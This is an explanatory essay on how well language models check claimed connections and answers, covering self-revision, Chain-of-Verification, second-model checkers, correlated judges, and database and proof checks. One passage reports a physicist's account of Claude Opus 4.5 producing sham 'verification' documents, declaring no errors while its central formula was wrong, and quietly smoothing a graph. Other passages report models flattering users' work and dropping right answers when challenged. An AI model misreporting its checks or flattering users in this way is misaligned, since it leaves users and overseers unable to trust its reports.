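One of Zhang's results is very close to this example. Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and changed only 5.4% of the right ones to wrong. But because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones, it lost 159 right answers and gained 122.

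Zhang tested 29 open models, though not all of them on every task. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause questions about whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Most of the declines on BoolQ were small, with 12 of the 20 under one percentage point. But Devstral 2 fell from 91% to 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang counts answers in the wrong format as errors, which may explain part of that drop.

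Some of the improvements also call for caution. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. Several capable models started with surprisingly low scores on these fairly easy problems. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, got only 41% right, while a much smaller model specialized in mathematics got 79%. The first prompt may have left too little room to work through the problem, so part of the improvement could come from a second chance to do the calculation rather than from detecting an error.

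The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ questions with five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep their first answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. The more forcefully the prompt encouraged a change, the more right answers the models abandoned compared with the wrong ones they fixed.

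Models also differ in how they react to a user's challenge. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's answers were stable, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to being told outright that it was wrong, even though its stated confidence was moderately informative. If a model like that abandons a connection after the user objects, its reversal is only weak evidence that the connection is wrong.

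A model can also approve right and wrong answers alike, so its approval doesn't help the user tell them apart. On GSM8K, Zhang told OLMo 3 7B to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a definite error. The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and Zhang kept another 432 by default because the model gave no clear verdict. About 60% of the answers were wrong, and revision corrected none of them.

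### What revision does to a batch of connections

Accuracy is a misleading way to judge revision when most of the guesses are false. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 proposed connections are real. If the model reviews them and withdraws 35% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones, it keeps 19 real connections and 637 false ones. If each withdrawn false connection counts as a correct answer, accuracy rises from 2% to 36%, but precision, the share of kept connections that are real, rises only from 2% to 2.9%.

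Revision at these rates would look very successful in a table of accuracy scores, but a user who believed a surviving connection would still be wrong 97% of the time. The rates come from questions with definite answers, so they are only an illustration.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav and colleagues are more optimistic about revision than Zhang. They looked at five sets of results from commercial and open models on puzzles, expert questions and word games, and found that revision improved the combined score on every benchmark.

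The largest gains came on SAT, a logic problem in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions one by one. Revision eliminated an average of 66% of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and none of its correct answers became wrong.

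Stav and colleagues then looked at 23 kinds of task within a harder reasoning benchmark. Two other models rated how easy each kind is to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Revision tended to help more on tasks that scored higher on either measure. It raised accuracy by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles but lowered it by 4 points on movie recommendations, which scored low on both. The ratings are rough, and some tasks don't fit the trend, but it makes sense that revision works best when there is something definite to check. There rarely is when the claim is that two poems express the same grief.

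Higher accuracy doesn't always mean that a model has found its mistakes. Haiku got 22 of 200 very hard multiple-choice questions right, and 27 after revising its answers, an improvement small enough to be luck. It changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and 22 of its wrong answers to right ones. Much of this looks like guessing again. The score could rise only because the model had so few right answers to lose.

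Of these tasks, the word game Codenames is the closest to finding a connection. One player gives a one-word clue that links several words, and another tries to pick those words while avoiding the rest. Four of the five scores improved after revision, two of them clearly. But Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. When no answer is definitely right, a model can change its answer just because it was invited to revise it.

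Even Codenames has a score, based on whether the other player picks the right words. The score measures whether a link is recognizable, not whether it is true. All the other studies of self-checks here use questions with known answers, so the researchers could distinguish recoveries from new mistakes. Open-ended connections usually have no known answers, so we can't use the published recovery and harm rates to judge how well revision works on them.

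A model may fail to find its mistake even when it is given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their own wrong reasoning together with the correct answer. The models had to write themselves a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that models that fail with this much help are unlikely to succeed without it. That is plausible, but writing a useful hint is a different skill from spotting an error, and these models are far weaker than the leading ones.

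### Reporting a check that never happened

A model may also report checks that it hasn't done. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes this in *Vibe physics* (2026), an account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in December 2025. The calculation concerned the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. Schwartz gave only text instructions, and Claude did the algebra, wrote the programs and drafted the paper.

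After three days, the draft was 20 pages long and looked professional. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with a standard approximation, Claude kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that didn't appear in the paper. When asked about one of these, Claude wrote that it was "not a verification". One graph looked just as Schwartz had hoped, but Claude had left out a source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

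Asking Claude to check its work again caught some errors but not all. Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to repeat the request until it found nothing new. At one stage, Claude reported no remaining errors even though the central formula, on which all the later results depended, was wrong. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to work out that this was the problem. Claude corrected the formula once Schwartz told it which part was wrong and what to derive again.

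This fits an earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues, which Zhang cites, that finding a mistake and correcting a known one are separate abilities. The checks that worked in Schwartz's project were specific. Schwartz named standard tests from the field, such as whether the result agreed with simpler calculations where it should. Claude ran each one in about five minutes, and each revealed errors in the equations or the code.

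The final paper contains a new theorem, and Schwartz estimates that AI made the project go about ten times faster. This is one expert's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced, so it can't show how often models report checks they haven't done. But it does show why a model's claim to have verified a connection is not enough. A user can ask for the specific comparison or calculation that would have exposed a false connection, and then check whether the model did it.

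## Does a second model or a fresh context check better?

A second model usually checks better than the model that made the guess, but even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A fresh context (a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier one) only stops a model from copying or defending what it has already written. It doesn't change the model's knowledge or usual assumptions.

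Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed only a separate conversation to reject the unjustified step in its Putnam answer. A separate conversation would probably not have helped GPT-4o Mini, which overrated the effectiveness of every useless medicine.

### Answering questions without seeing the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested a way to separate checking from guessing within one model. The model works through four steps:

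1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that could expose mistakes in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the answers.

In their example, ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The questions about their birthplaces produced the answers Chicago and Boston, so neither belonged on the list.

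The versions of the method differ in what the model's prompt includes during the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either.

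The main tests used Llama 65B, an early open model. One set of 56 questions asked for people in a given profession born in a given city.

| | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Most of the improvement came from asking the questions, and hiding the draft added another three to seven percentage points. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also lost more than a third of the right ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as relatively small. The odds that a name was right were about 2.8 times as high on the final list as in the draft.

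The method works because the model was more accurate when answering individual questions than when writing lists. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly, but only about 17% of the names in its lists were right.

Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of lists, the factored version had 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In some examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated, so "Where was Clinton born?" is a better check than "Was Clinton born in New York?"

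The results were even better for short biographies, where Dhuliawala and colleagues added a separate step that compared each answer with the draft. The share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That is roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts before the check, and 8.8 and 3.5 after it, so the check removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones.

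*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later version of the method, in which the model answers its questions from retrieved documents and retrieves more when its confidence is low. This version adds outside evidence as well as a fresh look.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested only factual errors, and a false connection may contain none. A model would correctly answer questions about when Lincoln and Kennedy were elected, but those answers wouldn't test the supposed link between the two men. The questions have to be about the link itself. If a model says that one person wrote two letters because both misspell "receive", the questions should cover how common the misspelling is and how the letters differ, as well as whether both contain it. The method could include such questions, but the published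 gains don't show how well a model would answer them.

### Checkers from other model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models by having them solve problems and check one another's answers. The models came from seven families, each with related models of different sizes. The nine problem sets included Sudoku, logic, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

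Each checker received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". A model therefore checked its own answer in a separate prompt, so the experiment tested a fresh context as well as a second model.

Lu and colleagues measure the value of a check by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of the checker − accuracy of the solver

If a system keeps asking the solver for answers until the checker accepts one, the share of accepted answers that are right will, in the long run, equal the checker's precision. Verifier gain is therefore the improvement over taking the solver's first answer. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, especially when they allowed ten attempts.

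Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but the word "wait" doesn't prove that a check took place, and four model families are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

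They also found that a checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer when the solver's solutions resembled its own. This fits a paper they cite by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), which reports that models recognize and favor their own writing. Recognition isn't necessary for the effect, however. A model that found an argument convincing when it wrote it will probably find it convincing again, even with the author's name removed, which limits how much a fresh context can help.

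The comparison between families has a weakness, because verifier gain depends on how good the solver is. Take the checker from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones:

| Accuracy of the solver | Precision after the check | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.4% | 6.4 points |
| 50% | 81.8% | 31.8 points |
| 90% | 97.6% | 7.6 points |

When a strong model checks its own answers, there are few errors to remove. When it checks answers from other families, many of the solvers are weaker, so they have more room to improve and their mistakes may be easier to spot. This difference could explain some of the advantage of using a checker from another family. A cleaner test would have a model and a similarly able model from another family judge the same set of answers.

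Checks also helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions of fact, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A claimed link between two historical events is probably more like a question of fact. If a third event caused both, but neither model has information about it, checking with a second model won't reveal it.

### When two checkers make the same mistakes

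A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example with 20 real connections among 1,000, the first checker accepts 18 real connections and 196 false ones. A second checker with the same error rates and independent mistakes would accept 90% of the 18 and 20% of the 196, leaving 16.2 real connections and 39.2 false ones on average. Precision would rise from 8.4% to 29.2%.

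If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts all 214 and precision stays at 8.4%, so the second check adds nothing.

Real checkers fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families overlap. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

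Kohli calculated the correlation between each two judges' mistakes. It is 0 when one judge's mistakes have no relationship to the other's, and 1 when they always err on the same items. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

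Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error rates as the real ones, and their vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel's vote was right 72% of the time. All nine real judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9% of them, although independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. Items being hard for all the judges explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items more finely by difficulty.

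The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. But nobody knows in advance which judge will be best, and the average judge scored only 67.5%, so the vote was still useful. People disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

Kohli repeated the test on a task closer to judging a connection, in which the models chose the better of two explanations for what happened. The nine judges were worth 2.48 votes. The panel was right 88.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 91.2% of the time.

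We can use Kohli's average correlation to estimate what a typical second checker might add to the earlier example. This assumes the correlation is the same for real and false connections, which may not hold.

| Correlation between the two checkers' mistakes | Real connections left | False connections left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 39.2 | 29.2% |
| 0.39 | 16.9 | 100.5 | 14.4% |
| 1 | 18 | 196 | 8.4% |

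At a correlation of 0.39, the second checker raises precision by 6 points where an independent one would raise it by nearly 21.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes may recover some of the loss. The methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers. Kohli also cites CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues that accounts for the correlations and reduced errors by up to 25%.

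The same arithmetic applies to the proposer. The checker sees only false connections that were plausible enough for the proposer to suggest. A checker trained on similar text in a similar way will often accept them too.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

The same problem appears when models give detailed opinions. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the models' reviews with the original human reviews.

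Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers as closely as other people's did. But all eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even when Mueller and colleagues pooled all eight reviews, they left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. That figure doesn't account for problems that only the models found.

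The study also had nine models make the final decision on papers after reading the reviews. After reading reviews written by other models, all nine recommended accepting one paper that the conference had rejected, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). When they read the original human reviews of the same paper, most agreed with the conference.

The overall rates show the same tendency as that one paper, which could be a fluke on its own. All nine decision-makers contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The decision-makers were the same, so the reviews must account for the difference. Some difference was likely anyway, because the conference had based its own decisions on the human reviews.

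A conference's decision is also not a reliable measure of a paper's quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The study therefore shows that models disagree with human judgments in the same cases, which is a weaker result than showing that they are wrong in the same cases.

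Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both made the reviewers' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

There is good evidence that a single AI review can be excellent. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors considered unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with the results from Mueller and colleagues, because one model may review as well as a person, or better, even though an eighth model adds much less than an eighth person would.

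### How often checkers are wrong

Correlation matters less if each checker rarely errs, but model checkers err fairly often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers that developers use to reward models during training. The table shows some of its error rates, converted to the measures used here.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Precision if 2% are right |
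|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 4.8% |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 93.2% | 10.3% | 9.0 | 15.6% |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 95.6% | 19.8% | 4.8 | 9.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30.4 | 38.3% |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the checkers fairly. The studies of the weak judges counted errors against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, which could share mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score mathematical answers, was tested on wrong answers made by corrupting text, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. Still, when few answers are right, the ones it accepts are far more likely to be right than those accepted by the more lenient checkers, though it also rejects nearly two in five right answers.

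Most of the checkers in the survey also have a correct answer to compare with. A checker of new connections has no such answer, so its error rates may be higher.

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules usually make the opposite error, rejecting right answers. On the mathematics problems used to test the language model in the table, one such program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. On general science questions, where a right answer can take many forms, rule-based checkers accepted only 35–58% of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes depends on what it checks and who built it.

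A checker can miss a larger share of mistakes when a stronger model proposes the answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker without access to correct answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Even if the checker accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that the strong model's answer is right by only 1/0.83, or about 1.2, because it accepted 83% of that model's wrong answers. For the weak model, the limit is 1/0.32, or about 3.1.

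The same checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% of those to the easiest quarter. If the same pattern holds for checking connections, a checker will mostly approve the obvious ones and reject many of the difficult ones that people most want to find.

Studies of peer review show that models differ greatly in strictness. In *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026), several older OpenAI models approved more than 98% of 137 manuscripts, while o3 and GPT-5 approved close to the human rate of about 67%. By contrast, in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 published articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and about three quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection.

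The strictest of Hamroun's models did this for every article and the most lenient for 17.5%. A published article can still deserve major revision, so some of these verdicts may be fair. But an editor can't learn which articles are worse from a model that gives them all the same verdict. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Harsh reviewers can therefore miss real errors, and two reviewers may disagree only because one is stricter.

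Selective conferences reject most submissions, so a method that rejects every paper is usually right. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of using models to accept or reject papers at a realistic acceptance rate. Only one matched the conference's actual decisions more often than rejecting every paper would have, by 0.3 percentage points. None of the methods agreed with human decisions much more than chance would predict.

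### What the checker should see

A checker needs the evidence, but other information can influence its verdict without making it more accurate. The most useful things to hide at first are the proposer's conclusion and other checkers' opinions.

In the tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues, hiding the draft improved the answers. Seeing other reviewers' opinions seems to influence a checker much as seeing the draft does. Newsroom America reports that in the peer-review study, models' ratings moved closer together after the models read one another's reviews, but no closer to people's ratings. Each checker should therefore record its verdict before seeing any others.

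It is harder to decide whether the checker should see the proposer's reasoning. The reasoning may be the only thing to check, as with a mathematical proof. But it may also be a persuasive story made up after the guess, and a similar model is likely to be persuaded by it. One solution is for the checker to read the two anonymous letters first, list the evidence for and against a single author, and give a probability. It could then read the proposer's argument and check each factual claim. If the probability rises sharply and the user can't find a new fact that explains the change, the argument's wording probably caused it.

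This order resembles the most successful version of Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answered questions without the draft in its context and then compared its answers with the draft. Researchers have not yet shown that this order works as well for checking connections.

A narrow question also helps. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether a review had found an error that researchers had planted in a paper. The models were given a description of the error, so they only had to look for it in the review. If their verdicts were split or uncertain, Sonnet judged the case again with the whole paper. All three models agreed in 91.6% of cases, and the second stage reversed only 2.7% of the verdicts. Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, particularly as Sonnet took part in both stages. Still, shared assumptions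 are much less likely to affect the answer to "Does this review mention the error in the sample size?" than the answer to "Is this a good review?"

It might also help to tell a checker how rare real connections are. Liu's agents reported far fewer patterns after reading that one was unlikely to exist. That would make the checker stricter, but not necessarily better at telling real connections from false ones.

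### Testing a supposed breakthrough on an unfamiliar model

People who develop a theory over a long conversation with a chatbot often have the most to gain from a fresh context, because the old conversation shows how much they hope the theory is right and still contains the chatbot's earlier praise. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) gives them a procedure for checking their ideas.

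In the first step, the user takes the theory to a leading model that has never discussed it, preferably from a new account, or at least with memory and personalization turned off. The user decides beforehand how much weight to give the answer, then attaches a document with the theory and its evidence, along with a prompt that eggsyntax supplies.

The prompt asks whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this is real research or someone has been fooled. The model has to give a probability for each of several hypotheses. The prompt refers to "the attached project" without saying it is the user's own, because models tend to reassure people about their own work.

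Eggsyntax warns against showing an unfavorable verdict to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The new model can also become unreliable in a long discussion once the conversation reveals what the user wants.

The second step takes more work, and eggsyntax considers it more important. The user states a specific prediction that could turn out to be wrong, registers it publicly, and then runs an experiment to test it. They should write a short account and ask scientists for comments only after the experiment.

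One commenter tried the first step on their own draft, which argued that aging extends lifespan and which they considered close to crank science. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it highly, GPT-5 Thinking was somewhat more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's own opinion. In another reply, eggsyntax said that Gemini flattered too readily even with the prompt and would come off the list of suitable models. All three models are now out of date, but the test shows that a fresh context doesn't guarantee a critical answer.

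The prompt could also make a model too critical, because it mentions people who have been fooled. The user could get some idea of how reliable a verdict is by trying the same prompt on a few sound papers and a few bad ones.

Charlie Steiner objected that the advice defines science too narrowly, because scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment and find simpler explanations for known results. eggsyntax largely agreed but worried that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as permission to skip the test. Leaving out the exceptions seems reasonable for this audience, though it makes the second step a poor general definition of science.

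Another commenter thought that users should respond to the model's specific criticisms rather than decide in advance how much its verdict counts. eggsyntax replied that without such a commitment, it is too easy to dismiss an unwelcome answer. A user can do both by committing to take the verdict seriously and still checking whether each criticism is right.

The same commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new without mattering to anyone, and that "Is this novel?" is a weak question because models readily answer yes. Asking the model to search for earlier work on the idea is better. This follows the same principle as the open questions in Chain-of-Verification, and the user can look up whatever the search finds.

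The commenter also suspected that models are lenient with ideas that sound clever to a layperson, but not with good ideas that sound foolish at first. In eggsyntax's experience, models using the prompt still lean toward generous judgments. Neither had measured how many good but strange ideas the procedure would reject.

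## What can outside sources and proof checkers settle?

Outside sources can settle whether something is on record, and proof checkers can settle whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Most claimed connections involve more than that, so part of the claim usually stays unchecked. These checks still have a clear advantage over asking a second model, because a database entry or a rule of logic stays the same however plausible the proposer's argument sounds.

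### Naming what a group of genes has in common

Experiments in genetics often produce a list of genes that become more or less active together. Researchers then want to know which biological process the genes share, and a language model will readily name one. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a system that checks such a name against biological databases. It works in four steps:

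1. GPT-4 reads the list of genes, names a shared process and writes a few paragraphs about what the genes do.
2. The system splits this answer into claims, for example that six named genes are involved in a certain kind of cell signaling. It looks up the genes in 18 databases and labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. It revises the name and the paragraphs, then checks the revised paragraphs and the name again.
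4. It writes a final answer based on the results of both checks.

The databases supply the evidence, but GPT-4 interprets it, so this is only partly an external check. The GPT-4 version is from June 2023 and long outdated, so the design matters more here than the scores.

Wang and colleagues ran GeneAgent on 1,106 sets of genes with known functions, and it generated 15,903 claims. Nearly all the claims contained gene names that the system could look up, and it labeled 84% of these claims as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, with no clear verdict on the other 7%. Claims without full support appeared in 794 of the gene sets, and GeneAgent changed its answer for 703 of those sets.

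People reviewed GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten of the sets and judged 122 (92%) correct. They checked whether each verdict matched the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, not whether the claim was true, so a verdict based on an unsuitable database could count as correct. The sample also wasn't typical, because GeneAgent had refuted 21% of the claims in it. And the 92% accuracy doesn't measure how often GeneAgent supports a false claim.

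### Large and small improvements

Wang and colleagues compared GeneAgent with GPT-4 alone in several ways. The biggest improvement came in a test on 56 of the gene sets. GPT-4 listed several processes for each set, and the researchers counted how many exactly matched the results of g:Profiler, a standard program that finds categories containing more of the listed genes than expected by chance.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Processes listed | Matched g:Profiler |
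|---|---|---|
| Gene names only | 348 | 56.0% |
| Standard descriptions of the genes | 410 | 68.8% |
| GeneAgent's verification reports | 367 | 80.7% |

GeneAgent also consults g:Profiler when it writes those reports. Wang and colleagues switched g:Profiler off for gene sets from one large collection, the Gene Ontology, because it would have revealed the answers. They don't describe doing so for the 56 sets in this test, where they blocked a different database. GPT-4 may therefore have copied some of the matching terms from the reports. The test shows that the reports help GPT-4 reproduce the standard analysis, which a researcher could also get by running g:Profiler.

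The names improved much less. Wang and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two biomedical phrases are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1.

| Average similarity to the known name | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology (1,000 sets) | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST, proteins in cancer (50 sets) | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB, molecular functions (56 sets) | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring names. GeneAgent produced 170 names with a similarity above 0.9, while GPT-4 alone produced 104. GeneAgent also had 15 perfect scores, compared with three for GPT-4.

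A vague name can also score high. For genes that regulate how heart muscle thickens under stress, GeneAgent's answer was "regulation of cellular response to stress", which was closer to the known name than 98.9% of the candidate terms. Three quarters of the Gene Ontology names that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 were more similar to a broader category than to the right answer. Broad names are less likely to be wrong, but they are also less informative.

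Wang and colleagues also tried seven gene sets from mouse melanoma, a skin cancer. Two experts, who didn't know which system had written which answer, preferred GeneAgent's in six cases and neither in the seventh. Two of GeneAgent's names matched the known answer perfectly. But the known answers came from KEGG, a database of biological pathways and one of the 18 databases GeneAgent can consult, so this may have been another test of looking things up.

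For two of the mouse sets, the official answer was "Coronavirus disease 2019". The genes help build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, and KEGG lists many such genes under COVID-19, presumably because the virus interferes with ribosomes. That listing is no reason to think a coronavirus had anything to do with the tumors. GeneAgent named both sets after ribosomes and protein synthesis, which seems a better description. A lookup can confirm that genes share a category, but not that the category explains why they changed together in a particular experiment.

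### Right answers rejected and wrong ones endorsed

The preprint *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examines three gene sets for which the tool, also called GeneAgent, chose a poor name, and finds two kinds of failure. Sometimes the tool rejected an accurate name, such as "EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation" or "Prostate Cancer Progression", because its databases didn't cover enough. It also endorsed a wrong name, "Catecholamine Biosynthesis" (the production of adrenaline and related substances), because it had consulted an unsuitable database.

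An accurate database can still be the wrong one for checking a claim. For example, a database that links genes to diseases can't settle which chemical process the genes carry out, but a model might treat a loose association in it as support for a claim about that process.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding more databases. That should reduce wrongful rejections, but it also creates more chances of accidental support. Suppose each database independently has a 2% chance of seeming to support a false claim. If support from any one database is enough, a false claim has a 30% chance of passing with 18 databases. It would be safer to decide in advance which database is relevant to each kind of claim.

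It is also unclear what GeneAgent does when the genes have nothing in common. The 1,106 benchmark sets, another 191 that Wang and colleagues took from published articles, and the seven mouse sets all came with a known function. The study describes no random sets, which would be the natural null data. The lookup might not prevent false names for random genes, because GeneAgent takes the top five categories from some of its tools, and a ranked list can have a top five even when nothing on it fits well.

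### Invented references at a conference

Citations should be easier to check than gene functions, because a paper either exists or doesn't. Invented citations are becoming more common. According to Retraction Watch's digest *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found that about one in 277 papers published in early 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

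The machine-learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions for such references (ICLR, 2026). Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, then looked at the references that the software had flagged. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, checked every flagged reference again by hand. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers that were confirmed to contain invented references, and authors could appeal.

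The people were needed because the software had what ICLR calls a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers with non-English titles that the authors had translated into English. Such a paper is in a database but may not be listed under its translated title. A person who sees a German journal and a German author can guess that the title was translated and search for the original.

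Even a low error rate causes trouble when a paper has many references. If software wrongly flags 1% of real references, each independently, a paper with 50 real references has a 39% chance of having at least one flagged. At 5%, the rate that Kim and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro on sound citations in *HALLMARK*, the chance is 92%. Automatically rejecting every flagged paper would therefore punish many careful authors. ICLR said in an earlier policy statement that detection tools can give false positives and that a person would have to confirm a problem before the conference took action.

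Adding a person helps more here than adding a second similar program, which would probably fail on the same translated titles. But ICLR doesn't report how many flags people dismissed, so we can't tell how much they improved precision. It rejected 779 of the 19,525 submissions without a full review, a total that includes rejections for other violations. The account describes no human check of references that the software hadn't flagged, so we also don't know how many invented references it missed.

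The computational linguistics conference ACL used a similar combination of software and experts in 2026. During final checks, it found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. Reviewers had caught many others earlier.

Finding a paper proves that it exists, but a search can miss a real paper, so failing to find one leaves some doubt. An appeal is useful because an author can settle the matter by producing the paper. Even if the paper is real, somebody still has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

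### What a checked proof proves

Proof checkers offer a much stronger guarantee. A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a program to check it against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that mathematicians mostly use a program called Lean with mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Translating an ordinary proof into this form used to take years, but AI systems can now do much of the translation.

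On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, which Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes to a sign error.

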